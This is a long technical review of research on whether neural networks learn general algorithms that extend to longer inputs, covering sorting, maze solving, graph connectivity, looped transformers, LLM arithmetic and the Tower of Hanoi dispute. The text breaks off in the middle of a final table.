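The single-stage sorter repeatedly finds the next larger number, a procedure that works for lists of any length. It gives wrong answers on crowded lists because its lookup cannot separate close numbers, so strictly it is a heuristic. An LSTM counter fails in a similar way, because its steps are slightly unequal.

Earlier work suggests that a more precise lookup can be enough. In *Neural Execution Engines* (2020), Yan, Swersky and colleagues trained transformers to sort lists of up to eight numbers, but accuracy on lists of 100 was below 10%. Most errors were close to the right number, and attention became blurred after about eight outputs. Changes that helped the network tell close numbers apart improved its accuracy on short lists, but it still failed on long ones. Yan and colleagues then trained a network that hid the numbers it had already written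 from its own attention, and it sorted lists of 100 without error. Like McLeish and colleagues' adders, this network was newly trained, so its success shows only that imprecise attention had been an obstacle.

Belinda Li explains the permutation results in MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) by saying that models that use a heuristic early in training build it into their mechanisms and tend to generalize worse. Parity is an odd example of a heuristic, however, because it rules out only impossible arrangements. A program that computed parity first and then worked out the rest exactly would be right at every length. In the trained models, parity also stayed accurate for longer than the rest of the answer.

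The weakness seems to be in how these models work out the rest of the arrangement. Li and colleagues describe this mechanism as brittle and say it may depend on heuristics or memorization. They also trained models in which an early layer had to encode parity, either alone or together with the original permutation. Both versions learned the parity-associative method, but the models that also had to keep the permutation usually generalized better, which fits this reading. Learning parity early may therefore hurt generalization by displacing information that later layers need.

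The associative models' drop in accuracy near the training length needs a different explanation. A lack of layers is unlikely to be the cause, because Pythia-160M's 12 layers could handle 4,096 permutations if each layer doubled the number covered. The cause could be untrained positions or small errors in combining the rules. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes a network with this pairwise combination built in. After training on sequences of 4 to 18 permutations of five objects, it still had a low error rate on much longer sequences, in tests that went up to 180. The associative method can therefore extend to new lengths when the design supplies the order in which to combine the permutations, which Li and colleagues' models had to learn.

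## Mazes and graph connectivity, tested on structure as well as size

Numbers drawn from the same range are closer together in a longer list, so testing a sorting network on longer lists changes the structure of the problem as well as its size. With mazes, testers can change the two separately. One maze-solving network solved mazes eleven times as wide as any in its training data, but often failed on mazes of the training size when testers changed the layout slightly.

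### Networks that can run longer on larger mazes

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced the maze task. A network receives a picture of a maze with the start and goal shown in color, and must mark every square on the path between them. Its output is scored by exact match. A 9×9 picture contains a 5×5 grid of cells, and the other squares are the walls and openings between cells.

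A maze-solving program takes more steps on a larger maze, but an ordinary network applies the same number of layers to every maze. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, used networks that repeat one block of four layers with the same weights. Like the Neural GPU, these networks update each square from its neighbors, but the tester chooses how many times to repeat the block.

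Repeating networks, which apply the same layers many times, were trained on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 with 20 repetitions. They solved about half of 13×13 mazes with 20 repetitions and more than 70% with 25. Ordinary networks, with separate weights in every layer, did worse at every depth compared. In another task, networks had to give the running parity of a string of bits. After training on 32-bit strings, the repeating networks got more than 90% of longer strings right when they ran for longer. Ordinary networks with 132 to 528 layers got at most 53% of 40-bit strings right.

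The gain from extra repetitions is better evidence of a step-by-step procedure than the scores alone, because the weights stayed the same. But it does not show what the procedure is. Running longer could also make the answer worse, which researchers call overthinking. In one example, a network had the correct path for two repetitions and then changed a few squares.

In 2022, two groups tried to make long runs more reliable. Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues fed the maze back in at every repetition so that the network could not lose it. They also trained the network to finish from the partly completed state left by a random number of repetitions. This makes it harder for the network to depend on how long it has been running, much as the resets did in Cai and colleagues' recursive programs. Anil, Pokle and colleagues used an implicit network, in which a separate solver searches for a state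 that another repetition would leave unchanged, and the answer comes from that state.

### Starts with several exits, and mazes with loops

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested the best network from each group. They call Bansal and colleagues' network DT-Net and Anil and colleagues' network PI-Net. Both had trained only on 9×9 mazes in which the start was a dead end and exactly one route led to the goal.

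With 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved all 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9×9 to 99×99, when the mazes were of the same kind as in training. The largest have 2,500 cells, compared with 25 in training. With only 100 mazes per size, the error rate at any one size could still be as high as about 3%, but a rule that worked only on small mazes would almost certainly have failed.

PI-Net was nearly perfect on mazes up to 59×59 and less accurate on larger ones. Its accuracy depended on a memory setting in the solver. It failed on every 49×49 maze at what was apparently the original setting, but raising the setting restored its accuracy without any change to the weights. That failure was a performance limit, so it isn't evidence about what the network had learned.

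Knutson and colleagues then allowed the start to be almost anywhere, so it often had several exits. At 9×9, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. Some of the new starts were still dead ends, so DT-Net's accuracy on mazes whose start had several exits must have been below 0.72. Accuracy fell further with each additional exit but hardly changed with maze size. Some wrong answers missed only a square or two, often near the start, while others left out long stretches of the path.

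Finally, they removed walls at random, which creates loops and therefore more than one route. Accuracy dropped quickly as the number of loops grew, and running DT-Net for more than 30 repetitions did not change its answers.

### Dead-end filling

DT-Net's wrong answers on these mazes still contained the loops. This is typical of dead-end filling, an algorithm that works as follows:

1. Find every open square, other than the start and the goal, that has only one open neighbor.
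2. Fill those squares in, as if they were walls.
3. Repeat until no such squares are left. The squares that remain open are the answer.

An example maze has seven squares. S, A, B and G lie in a row, with the start at S and the goal at G. C is below A, D is below C, and F is below B. A wall separates C from F.

| Round | Squares filled | Squares still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, F | S, A, B, C, G |
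| 2 | C | S, A, B, G |
| 3 | None | S, A, B, G |

The result is the correct path. If someone removes the wall between C and F, then A, C, F and B form a loop. The algorithm fills D, then stops because C and F now have two open neighbors each. Its answer includes C and F, although the shortest path is still S, A, B, G.

Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net's output with that of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and numbers of loops. The two outputs were identical in 98.8% of cases, including cases where both were wrong. On mazes without loops, every correct method gives the same output, so agreement there doesn't show which method DT-Net uses. Mazes with loops are more informative because dead-end filling gives a particular wrong answer on them, and DT-Net usually gave the same one.

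The intended task was to find the shortest path, which breadth-first search or Bellman-Ford would do in any maze. In a maze with only one route, filling the dead ends leaves the same path, whatever the maze's size, so neither the training data nor a test on larger mazes of the same kind could distinguish the two methods. Dead-end filling is a general algorithm if every valid maze has a single route, and in that case the 99×99 result is good evidence that DT-Net learned something close to it. But dead-end filling fails on mazes with loops, even at 9×9, so it is only a heuristic if those are valid inputs too.

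DT-Net does not exactly implement dead-end filling either. The algorithm never fills the start, so extra exits there don't affect it, but they often made DT-Net fail. The start always had one exit in training, so training never corrected how the network handled a start with more than one.

Another network may work in a similar way. *NeuralSolver* (2024) includes pictures of a recurrent network working on a maze, in which changes to the network's state spread inward from the dead ends. Such pictures are weaker evidence than matching wrong answers.

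Some researchers had attributed success on larger mazes to the network's state settling at a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net's state usually kept alternating between two values, even on mazes it solved, so a correct answer doesn't require a settled state. PI-Net's state always settled, but PI-Net was less accurate on the largest mazes, so settling doesn't guarantee a correct answer either.

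### Training on loops

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes that included loops. Even a very small number of loops sharply raised accuracy across test mazes of different sizes and loop counts. But as they added more loops, the networks became less able to handle larger mazes. The networks' outputs also no longer matched dead-end filling, and the researchers could not identify another algorithm that fit them.

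One likely reason is that the task became harder. In a maze with one route, a network can remove wrong squares by looking only at their neighbors, but in a maze with loops it has to compare the lengths of whole routes. The original DT-Net's perfect record on large mazes therefore depended partly on training data narrow enough for a simple local rule to work.

### Connectivity in random graphs, chains and cliques

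A test can also keep the size of the graph the same and change only its structure. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to decide whether a route connects each pair of nodes in a graph. They used a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, with an 8% chance of an edge between any two nodes. The networks got every pair right in nearly all new random graphs of this kind.

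They then tested the networks on two other types of graph, also with 20 nodes. One had two separate chains of ten nodes. The other had two separate cliques, groups of ten nodes in which every node has an edge to every other. Exact-match accuracy fell to almost zero on both. Adding layers and searching through many training settings did not help.

The design was not the obstacle, because a two-layer transformer can solve both types by matrix powering. Write the graph as a table A, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 1 for each node with itself. Multiplying A by itself k − 1 times gives Aᵏ, whose entries count the walks of k steps between two nodes, where a step may also stay in place. An entry is above zero exactly when the two nodes are at most k edges apart. For a chain of four nodes, the rows for node 1 are:

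| Table | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Node 4 is three edges away, so its entry first rises above zero in A³.

A single attention layer can go directly from A to A³. Suppose each node already has a record of all nodes within r edges. Attention compares the records of nodes i and k, and gives the pair a positive score if both contain some node a. It then adds k's record to i's. If k's record contains j, the route from i to j has three parts, from i to a, from a to k and from k to j, each at most r edges long. Each layer therefore triples the distance covered:

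| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

With L layers the limit is 3ᴸ. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine edges apart, which is the limit for two layers.

Ye and colleagues also proved that no choice of weights can do better, for a simplified transformer without softmax whose weights are never negative. The proof considers two cases:

1. Some layer wrongly connects two separate parts of some graph. Only a limited number of nodes can have caused the mistake. A new graph can contain copies of those nodes and, elsewhere, a path of 3ᴸ + 1 edges. Nothing in the network can cancel a positive value, so the mistake remains in the output.
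2. No layer ever connects separate parts. Information then travels at most three times as far with each layer, so the network misses the connection between two nodes 3ᴸ + 1 edges apart.

Either way, the network fails on some graph that contains a path just over the limit. In experiments, two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to nine edges apart and unreliable beyond that. For three-layer networks, the limit was 27 edges. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of nine. A transformer with fixed depth therefore cannot have a general algorithm for connectivity by the strict definition. Only failures within the 3ᴸ limit, such as those on the chains and cliques, are evidence about what training produced.

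### How distant pairs favor a heuristic

The networks had learned a mixture of matrix powering and a rule based on degree, the number of neighbors a node has. Ye and colleagues showed that if a layer of the simplified transformer treats all nodes alike, its weights divide into two parts. The local part combines information only along edges, as matrix powering requires. The global part uses the nodes' degrees, regardless of which nodes share edges, so it scores two nodes as connected if both have many neighbors.

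This rule often works on random graphs, where nodes with several neighbors usually belong to the same large group. It cannot work on two cliques, because every node has nine neighbors, so a node's degree does not show which clique it is in. Degree also does not show which of two chains an inner node is in, since every inner node has two neighbors.

Whether training keeps the global part depends on a balance of two forces. Let D be the amount by which strengthening the global part would raise a pair's score, and p the probability that the network currently gives to the pair being connected. The net push against the global part is proportional to

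sum of D over separate pairs − sum of D × (1 − p)/p over connected pairs

Early in training, p is small for most connected pairs, so the second sum is large and both parts of the weights grow. Later, the local part learns the pairs within its reach. For a pair with p = 0.99, the factor (1 − p)/p is about 0.01, so the first sum dominates and the global part shrinks.

Connected pairs more than 3ᴸ edges apart upset this balance, because the local part cannot raise their scores. If p stays at 0.05 for such a pair, its factor is 19. Assuming D is the same for all pairs, it counts as much as 19 separate pairs, or about 1,900 connected pairs that the network has already learned. When the training data contain enough of these distant pairs, the global part remains.

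The theorem shows that the global part disappears if the penalty from separate pairs outweighs the reward from connected ones. It does not show that this will happen in a given training run, and it assumes the simplified transformer.

### Removing the graphs beyond the limit

The argument suggests leaving such graphs out of the training data. Ye and colleagues trained the same standard two-layer transformer only on random graphs in which no two connected nodes were more than nine edges apart. It then handled two chains of ten nodes and did better on two cliques. Since the design was unchanged, the earlier failure must have come from the training data.

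A few distant pairs did little harm. Simplified one-layer networks stayed perfect on two chains as long as the local part made up more than about 90% of the weights, by a measure based on their squared size. Excluding too much was harmful, however, because networks that can cover three edges learned to connect nodes only two edges apart when trained on graphs with distances of at most two. The improved networks therefore handle new arrangements of familiar distances but show no sign of extending to new distances.

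In the SCAN experiments, adding variety to the training data improved generalization. Here, removing the hardest examples helped, because a network with too few layers cannot solve them by the intended method, and training on them rewards any shortcut that gets some of them right.

### Looped transformers and the right number of loops

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so running more loops can extend the distance it covers in a graph without adding weights. If each loop triples that distance, two loops cover nine edges and four cover 81. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked out how far such a network can go beyond the number of loops used in training.

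Their network has one attention layer without softmax. Its input is a table P that replaces each node's value with a weighted average over the node and its neighbors. Applying P many times evens out the values within each connected group but never mixes separate groups. With suitable starting weights, everything the network learns comes down to a single number γ. For a graph with N nodes, the output after t loops is

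E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) × (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

where E is a table with 1/N in every position, which treats all pairs of nodes alike. If γ is exactly 1, the terms in E cancel and the network computes a pure power of P.

Training with K loops does not quite produce γ = 1. It chooses γ so that

γ^((3ᴷ − 1)/2) = κ / (κ + δ)

Here κ is the average number of separate groups beyond the first, and δ measures how far the averaging is from complete after K loops. If the averaging is incomplete, mixing in a little of E reduces the average error, so γ ends up slightly below 1. This difference hardly matters at the training depth, but the exponent roughly triples with every further loop. The table shows what happens to a network trained with three loops if the right-hand side is 0.9.

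| Loops | Averaging steps | Share of the graph's information left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 0.0001 |

With too few loops, the averaging does not reach the far ends of a group, and the network misses connections. With too many, E dominates and the network connects nodes in separate groups. A range of loop counts in between works. Yang and colleagues trained a network with three loops on paths of four nodes and tested it on two separate paths of 16 nodes. It got every pair right with six loops but made errors with fewer or more.

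This network resembles the LSTM counters, whose steps were slightly unequal. It has the right procedure with a slightly wrong constant, and the error grows with each repetition. Testing it with a poorly chosen number of loops would make it look as if it had learned nothing general. Trying many numbers and keeping the best would make it look more general than it is. Yang and colleagues did this when they tested transfer to denser random graphs, though they also proved that, under certain conditions, one can choose a suitable number from the training problem alone.

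More loops in training bring γ closer to 1 but can make training fail. If γ starts at 0.96, the factor multiplying the graph's information is 0.96⁴⁰ ≈ 0.20 with four loops, but 0.96³²⁸⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁸, with eight, which leaves almost none of that information for training to use. Networks with eight loops barely improved even with ten times the computing budget, but they succeeded when γ started closer to 1.

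### How a looped transformer loses its place

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked inside looped transformers with ordinary components for the cause of failure. In their main task, the input gives a starting item and a list of relations, and the network has to follow the relations one after another to reach a final item. Training inputs had up to 12 symbols, and the networks learned only from final answers.

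They compared two designs, MR-Loop and DR-Loop. MR-Loop runs one loop per input symbol and receives the input again at each one. It keeps the current item at the position where it will give its answer, and its attention moves one relation further along the list with each loop. When they replaced the stored item with one from another problem, the network applied the next relation from the original problem to the new item. This also worked at steps beyond the training length, which is strong evidence that the network was reusing one procedure. DR-Loop receives the input only once and passes the current item from position to position.

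MR-Loop also has to track which relation comes next. Liang and colleagues found that it internally marks each relation as unused or used. When they gave the 14th relation the "used" mark on inputs of 20 symbols, the share of correct steps there fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. Adding back the difference between the two marks, measured at earlier positions within the training range, restored the share to 93.8%.

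Both designs became unreliable on much longer inputs. With 30 symbols, MR-Loop got only 5.5% of the steps right at relations 12 to 19. When the researchers replaced its stored item with the one from a run on the first 20 symbols of the same input, accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%. The relations were therefore still usable, and most of the failure came from damage to the stored item. The "still to be used" mark also weakened at later positions. In DR-Loop, the average probability of the correct item fell from 0.98 at step 5 to 0.71 at step 16 of a 29-step problem.

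Neither design reliably corrected its mistakes, so errors accumulated over the steps. Accuracy can fall faster than a constant error rate per step would predict, because the error rate rises as the stored states get worse.

### Correct long answers without every step

Success on long inputs did not always mean that a network had followed every step. In another of Liang and colleagues' tasks, the network starts with a number s and repeatedly replaces it with the remainder of s × x + 1 after division by a fixed number M, where each step has its own multiplier x. With M = 50, MR-Loop gave correct answers beyond the training length, but the researchers could recover the early intermediate values only weakly from its internal states.

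This is possible because later steps can erase the effect of earlier ones. If one multiplier is 10 and the next is 5, s becomes 10s + 1 and then 50s + 6, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 50, so nothing before those two steps affects the answer. The longest training inputs contained 11 multipliers. If the multipliers are uniformly random from 0 to 49, the last 11 alone determine the answer about 72% of the time, so a long problem of this kind is often equivalent to one no longer than those in training.

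When M is a prime number, only multiplying by zero can merge different values in this way. MR-Loop generalized to longer inputs for all five composite values of M tested, but for only one of the three primes. DR-Loop failed for all three primes. The prime cases are therefore the better test of whether a network can carry a value through many steps.

The small looped transformers in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* avoid this gradual loss because no partly faded values carry over from one loop to the next. They evaluate fully bracketed logical expressions, such as ((1 or 0) and (not 0)). In each loop, the network uses a special position code that counts brackets to find the most deeply nested parts, then replaces each part with its value. The example becomes (1 and 1) after one loop and 1 after two, and the network then stops by itself. With weights set by hand, the procedure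 is provably correct at any depth, because each loop turns a valid expression into an equivalent one that is one level shallower.

Networks of this design, with only 280 adjustable weights, learned the same kind of solution from random starting weights. The design already included the operation of counting nested symbols, the restriction to the deepest parts and the stopping rule. The networks had to learn which symbols to count, how to group each operator with its inputs, and the result of each operation. As with the Bellman-Ford networks, the perfect scores are therefore better evidence that a network can carry out an exact procedure than that it can discover one.

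## Language models on arithmetic and long puzzles

In the cases so far, researchers generated most of the training data themselves, so they knew which lengths a network had seen. A pretrained language model learns from a huge amount of text, and usually nobody outside the company that built it knows what that text contains. A sum of two 12-digit numbers may be longer than any in training, or the training text may have included thousands like it. A tester therefore can't be sure that a long problem tests extrapolation.

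### Length borrowed from related tasks

Even a complete list of the sums in the training text would not settle whether a model had learned a general algorithm for addition, because training on long examples of one task can help a model solve longer problems in another. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, and these networks failed on longer sums. They then trained new networks on the same sums and on two related tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits. The related tasks were adding each column without carrying and marking the columns that produce a carry. For 58 + 67, the column digits are 1 and 5, and both columns produce a carry. The best of these networks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, although no addition problem in training had more than 16.

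The networks had extended addition only to 32 digits, the maximum length of the related tasks, and accuracy stayed low on longer problems. Someone who knew only about the addition problems would take this for extrapolation to twice the training length.

Addition did not improve on longer numbers when the second task was copying the first number, a task with the same format but no arithmetic, so longer inputs alone were not enough. Transfer worked best when the training lengths of the two tasks differed by no more than a factor of two. It also varied a lot between the five networks, which were trained on the same data with different random seeds. When transfer occurred, the two tasks usually depended on more of the same attention heads.

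Pretraining on ordinary text can improve results on longer problems in the same way, even when the text contains no problems in the test's format. Cai, Lee and colleagues took versions of SmolLM-360M, a small open language model, from different points in its pretraining and trained each on short sums and small mazes. The later the version, the better it did on longer sums and larger mazes. Before this extra training, the model could hardly add in the format they used, and the mazes used symbols that were new to it.

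### Short sums in a single pass

A language model can solve an arithmetic problem in two ways. It can give the answer immediately, so its fixed number of layers has to do the whole calculation in one pass. Or it can write out intermediate steps, so that each pass does only a small part of the calculation and the text stores the results. Success or failure with one method is weak evidence about the other.

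In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the immediate answers of four models released between 2021 and 2024, mainly Llama 3 8B. They used short problems such as 226 − 68, in which each number is a single token, the unit into which a model divides text. For Llama 3 8B, this limited the numbers and answers to the range from 0 to 1,000.

They traced the answers to individual neurons, which are single values inside the feedforward blocks. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a number's remainder after division, such as whether it is even, or to a pattern in its digits. Several neurons together determine the answer. For 226 − 68, suppose that one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150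 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third those ending in 8. Only the correct answer, 158, gets a boost from all three.

About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, 1.5% of that layer's total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's correct answers. The researchers could assign 91% of these neurons to a recognizable type of rule. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems to which that rule applies fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. Most answers stayed correct because several other rules still supported them. Disabling neurons from many of the rules that applied to a given problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published versions from throughout its training, disabling 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage the researchers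 examined. They found no sign of an earlier method that these rules had replaced.

Nikankin and colleagues call Llama 3 8B's method of arithmetic a "bag of heuristics." A rule about the last digit works for numbers of any size, but a rule about the range from 150 to 180 does not help with an answer near 40,000. Covering the numbers up to 1,000 takes about 33 ranges of width 30, and covering those up to a million takes about 33,000. If the model learned too few range rules in training, its wrong answers on larger numbers should often have the right last digit but the wrong size. The researchers could not test this prediction because the model splits larger numbers into several tokens.

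Because of the splitting, a set of heuristics could also serve as one step of a general algorithm. A model that reads numbers in blocks of three digits could add them block by block, passing on a carry, as the school method does with single digits. Two blocks and a possible carry make 1,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 2 million cases. Rules that got all of these right would work for numbers of any length if something else lined up the blocks and passed on the carries. But the rules would have to be very reliable, because with 99% accuracy per block, a 100-digit sum, which has 34 blocks, would come out right only 71% of the time. The neurons therefore show how these models answered short sums in one pass, but not whether a model could add long numbers by writing out the steps.

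### Writing out the steps

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, compared the two ways of answering with LaMDA, a family of Google language models. They first trained the models to give the parity of a string of bits immediately. The models were nearly perfect at the training lengths of up to about 20 bits but did much worse on longer strings, up to 40 bits. Increasing the model size from 244 million to 64 billion weights made little difference.

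In another experiment, every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones varied. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were perfect within that range and no better than chance outside it. Untrained positions cannot explain this failure, because every string had the same length. The failure matches the stored counts that Liu and colleagues described.

The researchers then trained the models to write the running parity after each bit before giving the answer. This should make the task easy at any length, because each step needs only the previous result and the next bit. The models still failed on longer strings, making errors even in the first few steps, although those steps were no different from the first steps of a short string. They were apparently attending to the wrong bits. Padding that kept the right bit at a familiar distance helped but did not solve the problem.

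Prompting worked much better. The researchers left the weights of a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model unchanged and put a few short worked examples in its input. They presented parity as a series of coin flips and asked whether the coin still showed heads. With examples of about four flips, the model could write out solutions for up to 20 flips with accuracy well above chance. When they also trained the model on problems that came with worked examples, the error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the solution, whereas it jumped on long problems for models trained without such examples. A constant error rate is a good sign that a model applies the same procedure at every step, even if its final answers get worse with length.

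The format may partly explain the result. Each coin flip was labeled with a number and a person's name, which the model could use to find the next flip, whereas the strings of bits had no labels. In a more artificial format, which the model handled poorly before this training, training with worked examples did not carry over to longer problems. Worked examples also helped little on a second task, tracking the values of variables in a short program. The researchers suggest that worked examples help when pretraining has already given the model most of the skill, which fits the later results with SmolLM.

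### Labels for places and records of changes

Recent theory explains why labels matter. With enough written steps, a transformer with suitable weights can in principle carry out any computation, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* shows that it may not learn to do so at every length. If the model writes with a fixed set of symbols and uses ordinary position codes, the theory of C-RASP guarantees extension to longer problems only for tasks that a circuit of fixed depth could solve. Most theorists believe that this excludes tracking the arrangement of five objects through a long series of permutations.

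The difficulty comes from two familiar obstacles, finding a place among repeated symbols and finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. The paper offers a remedy for each:

1. Every place gets its own label, or signpost. Longer problems need more labels, so the set of symbols has to grow with the problem.
2. The written steps record changes instead of values. If a variable that started at 0 went from 0 to 1, then from 1 to 0, and then from 0 to 1 again, it has become 1 twice and stopped being 1 once. Comparing these counts shows that it is now 1, and the model does not have to find the latest entry.

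With both remedies, an idealized learner can extend any computation to longer problems, using a number of written steps proportional to the computation's length.

For parity, the model only needs to record changes. It alternates between writing "even" and "odd," starting with "even," until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, which has three 1s, it writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last word is the answer. The model only has to compare the number of words it has written with the number of 1s, so it never has to find a particular bit.

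Transformers with 25 million weights were trained on problems of length up to 30 and tested on lengths up to 60. With this format, they generalized on parity to twice the training length, but with the ordinary running parity they failed. On permutations of five objects, labels alone let them generalize to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of changes improved the results further. These scores come from the best three seeds for each format, chosen partly by their performance on longer problems, so a typical run would do worse.

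The same idea helped three pretrained models without further training: Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B, all released in 2024 or early 2025. When the steps in the worked examples were labeled with ordinary numbers, the models generally did better on the permutation task and on logical formulas, especially at the longer lengths tested, up to 30. Since relabeling the steps can restore some of a model's accuracy, failure in one format is weak evidence that the model lacks the procedure.

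Labels don't make all tasks equally easy to extend. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, studied a one-layer transformer without position codes that tracks a changing state. Each step of their problems has its own variable name, which serves as a label. They compared two kinds of change:

- A dial with six positions turns by some amount at each step. Exactly one turn leads from any position to any other.
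- A permutation rearranges five objects at each step, and the network follows one of them. Of the 120 permutations, 24 move an object from the first place to the third.

They proved that ordinary gradient training on short problems produces a network that handles much longer problems of the first kind. If d is the greatest length the setting allows, the network reaches length dᶜ, for some constant c between 0 and 1. For the second kind, it reaches only a fixed multiple of the training length. Training on the first kind concentrates attention sharply on the two entries that matter for the next step. With the second kind, other entries keep some of the attention, and longer problems have more of these entries.

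The researchers also proved that the network can get past this limit by training on its own written solutions in stages. A network trained on length 8 solves problems of length 16, its solutions become the training data for the next stage, and the length doubles again. The experiment and the proof both use a small network on an artificial task, but the result is also a warning about pretrained models. A developer who trains a model on its own longer solutions extends the training range, and an outside tester cannot see where it now ends.

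### New maps and longer routes

In tests of language models, longer problems are often also unfamiliar ones. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, separated the two properties by training an eight-layer transformer to find shortest routes on grid maps. The network first learned the layout of all the maps from random walks, then learned shortest routes on only one of them. Given a start and a goal, it wrote the moves (north, south, east or west) with no reasoning beforehand.

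On maps that shared no points with the training map, the network found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when the route was no longer than those in training. On longer routes, accuracy fell sharply, even on the training map. The drop is unlikely to come from sequence positions the network never saw in training, because the random walks it trained on were much longer than any of the routes.

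The network might fail on long routes only because they contain more places to go wrong. To check this, Tong and colleagues cut each long route into two parts of a familiar length and gave the network each part as a separate problem.

| Measure | Routes of 21 to 30 moves | Routes of 31 to 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route right | 77% | 53% |
| Both parts right when asked separately | 85% | 80% |
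| Whole route right, when both parts were right | 81% | 59% |

The share of whole routes solved would have fallen to about 73% if only the middle row had changed between the two columns, and to about 58% if only the last row had changed. Most of the decline therefore comes from routes whose parts the network could solve. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, meaning that the network cannot reliably keep applying what it learned.

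Another possible explanation is that the network judges direction poorly when the goal is far away. The researchers found signs that it follows a rule of moving to a neighboring point closer to the goal. On a long route, the goal is farther away than any in the route training, and cutting the route in half brings it back within the familiar range. If this explanation is right, the network's rule is a heuristic that works on any map but only up to a certain distance.

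Adding a few routes of 32 or 34 moves, about 1% of the training data, raised accuracy on routes of 30 moves to nearly 90%. Adding many routes of 22 or 24 moves helped little, and adding routes of 80 moves lowered accuracy. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the network for each correct route, never did better than the best ordinary training. Generating ten routes and keeping the shortest improved the scores, but they still fell as routes got longer. The first result matters most for pretrained models, because if 1% of the data can produce success at a given length, that success is weak evidence of a general algorithm unless the tester knows that the training data contained nothing slightly longer.

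### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about such tests concerns a children's puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks of different sizes sits on one of three pegs. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A short recursive method solves it for any number of disks:

1. Move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg.
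2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the other disks onto it.

Steps 1 and 3 are the same puzzle with one fewer disk. Each additional disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. The models, which dated from early 2025 and included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to list every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Near that point, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

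The paper concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the results as further evidence that reasoning models do not reason reliably beyond their training distribution.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the test was at fault. One of his objections was that the longest answers could not fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and some 82,000 for 13, so no model could have listed the moves for 13 or more disks, whatever it had learned. Shojaee and colleagues removed these sizes from a revised version. Lawsen acknowledges that the limit cannot explain failures at eight or nine disks. He suggests that models end their answers before reaching it, and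 cites an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long." Shojaee and colleagues reply in the revised paper that the first wrong move usually came long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

Another objection was that some items had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat under certain restrictions. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the test counted every answer to these items as a failure. The revised paper leaves out these items too, and notes that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, even though the puzzle with three pairs takes only 11 moves to solve.

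Lawsen also asked for a program instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, all from the first half of 2025, wrote short programs that solve the puzzle with 15 disks. He ran too few trials to estimate success rates reliably. The programs show that the models could state the general algorithm, though the models may have reproduced it from one of its many published versions. The programs do not show that a model can carry out the algorithm in text for the 32,767 moves that 15 disks require.

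### How small slips add up

A model that follows the right method with occasional slips would also fail on large puzzles, because errors add up over moves as they do over the digits of a long sum. If slips are independent, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move solves a ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36).

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
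|---|---|---|---|---|
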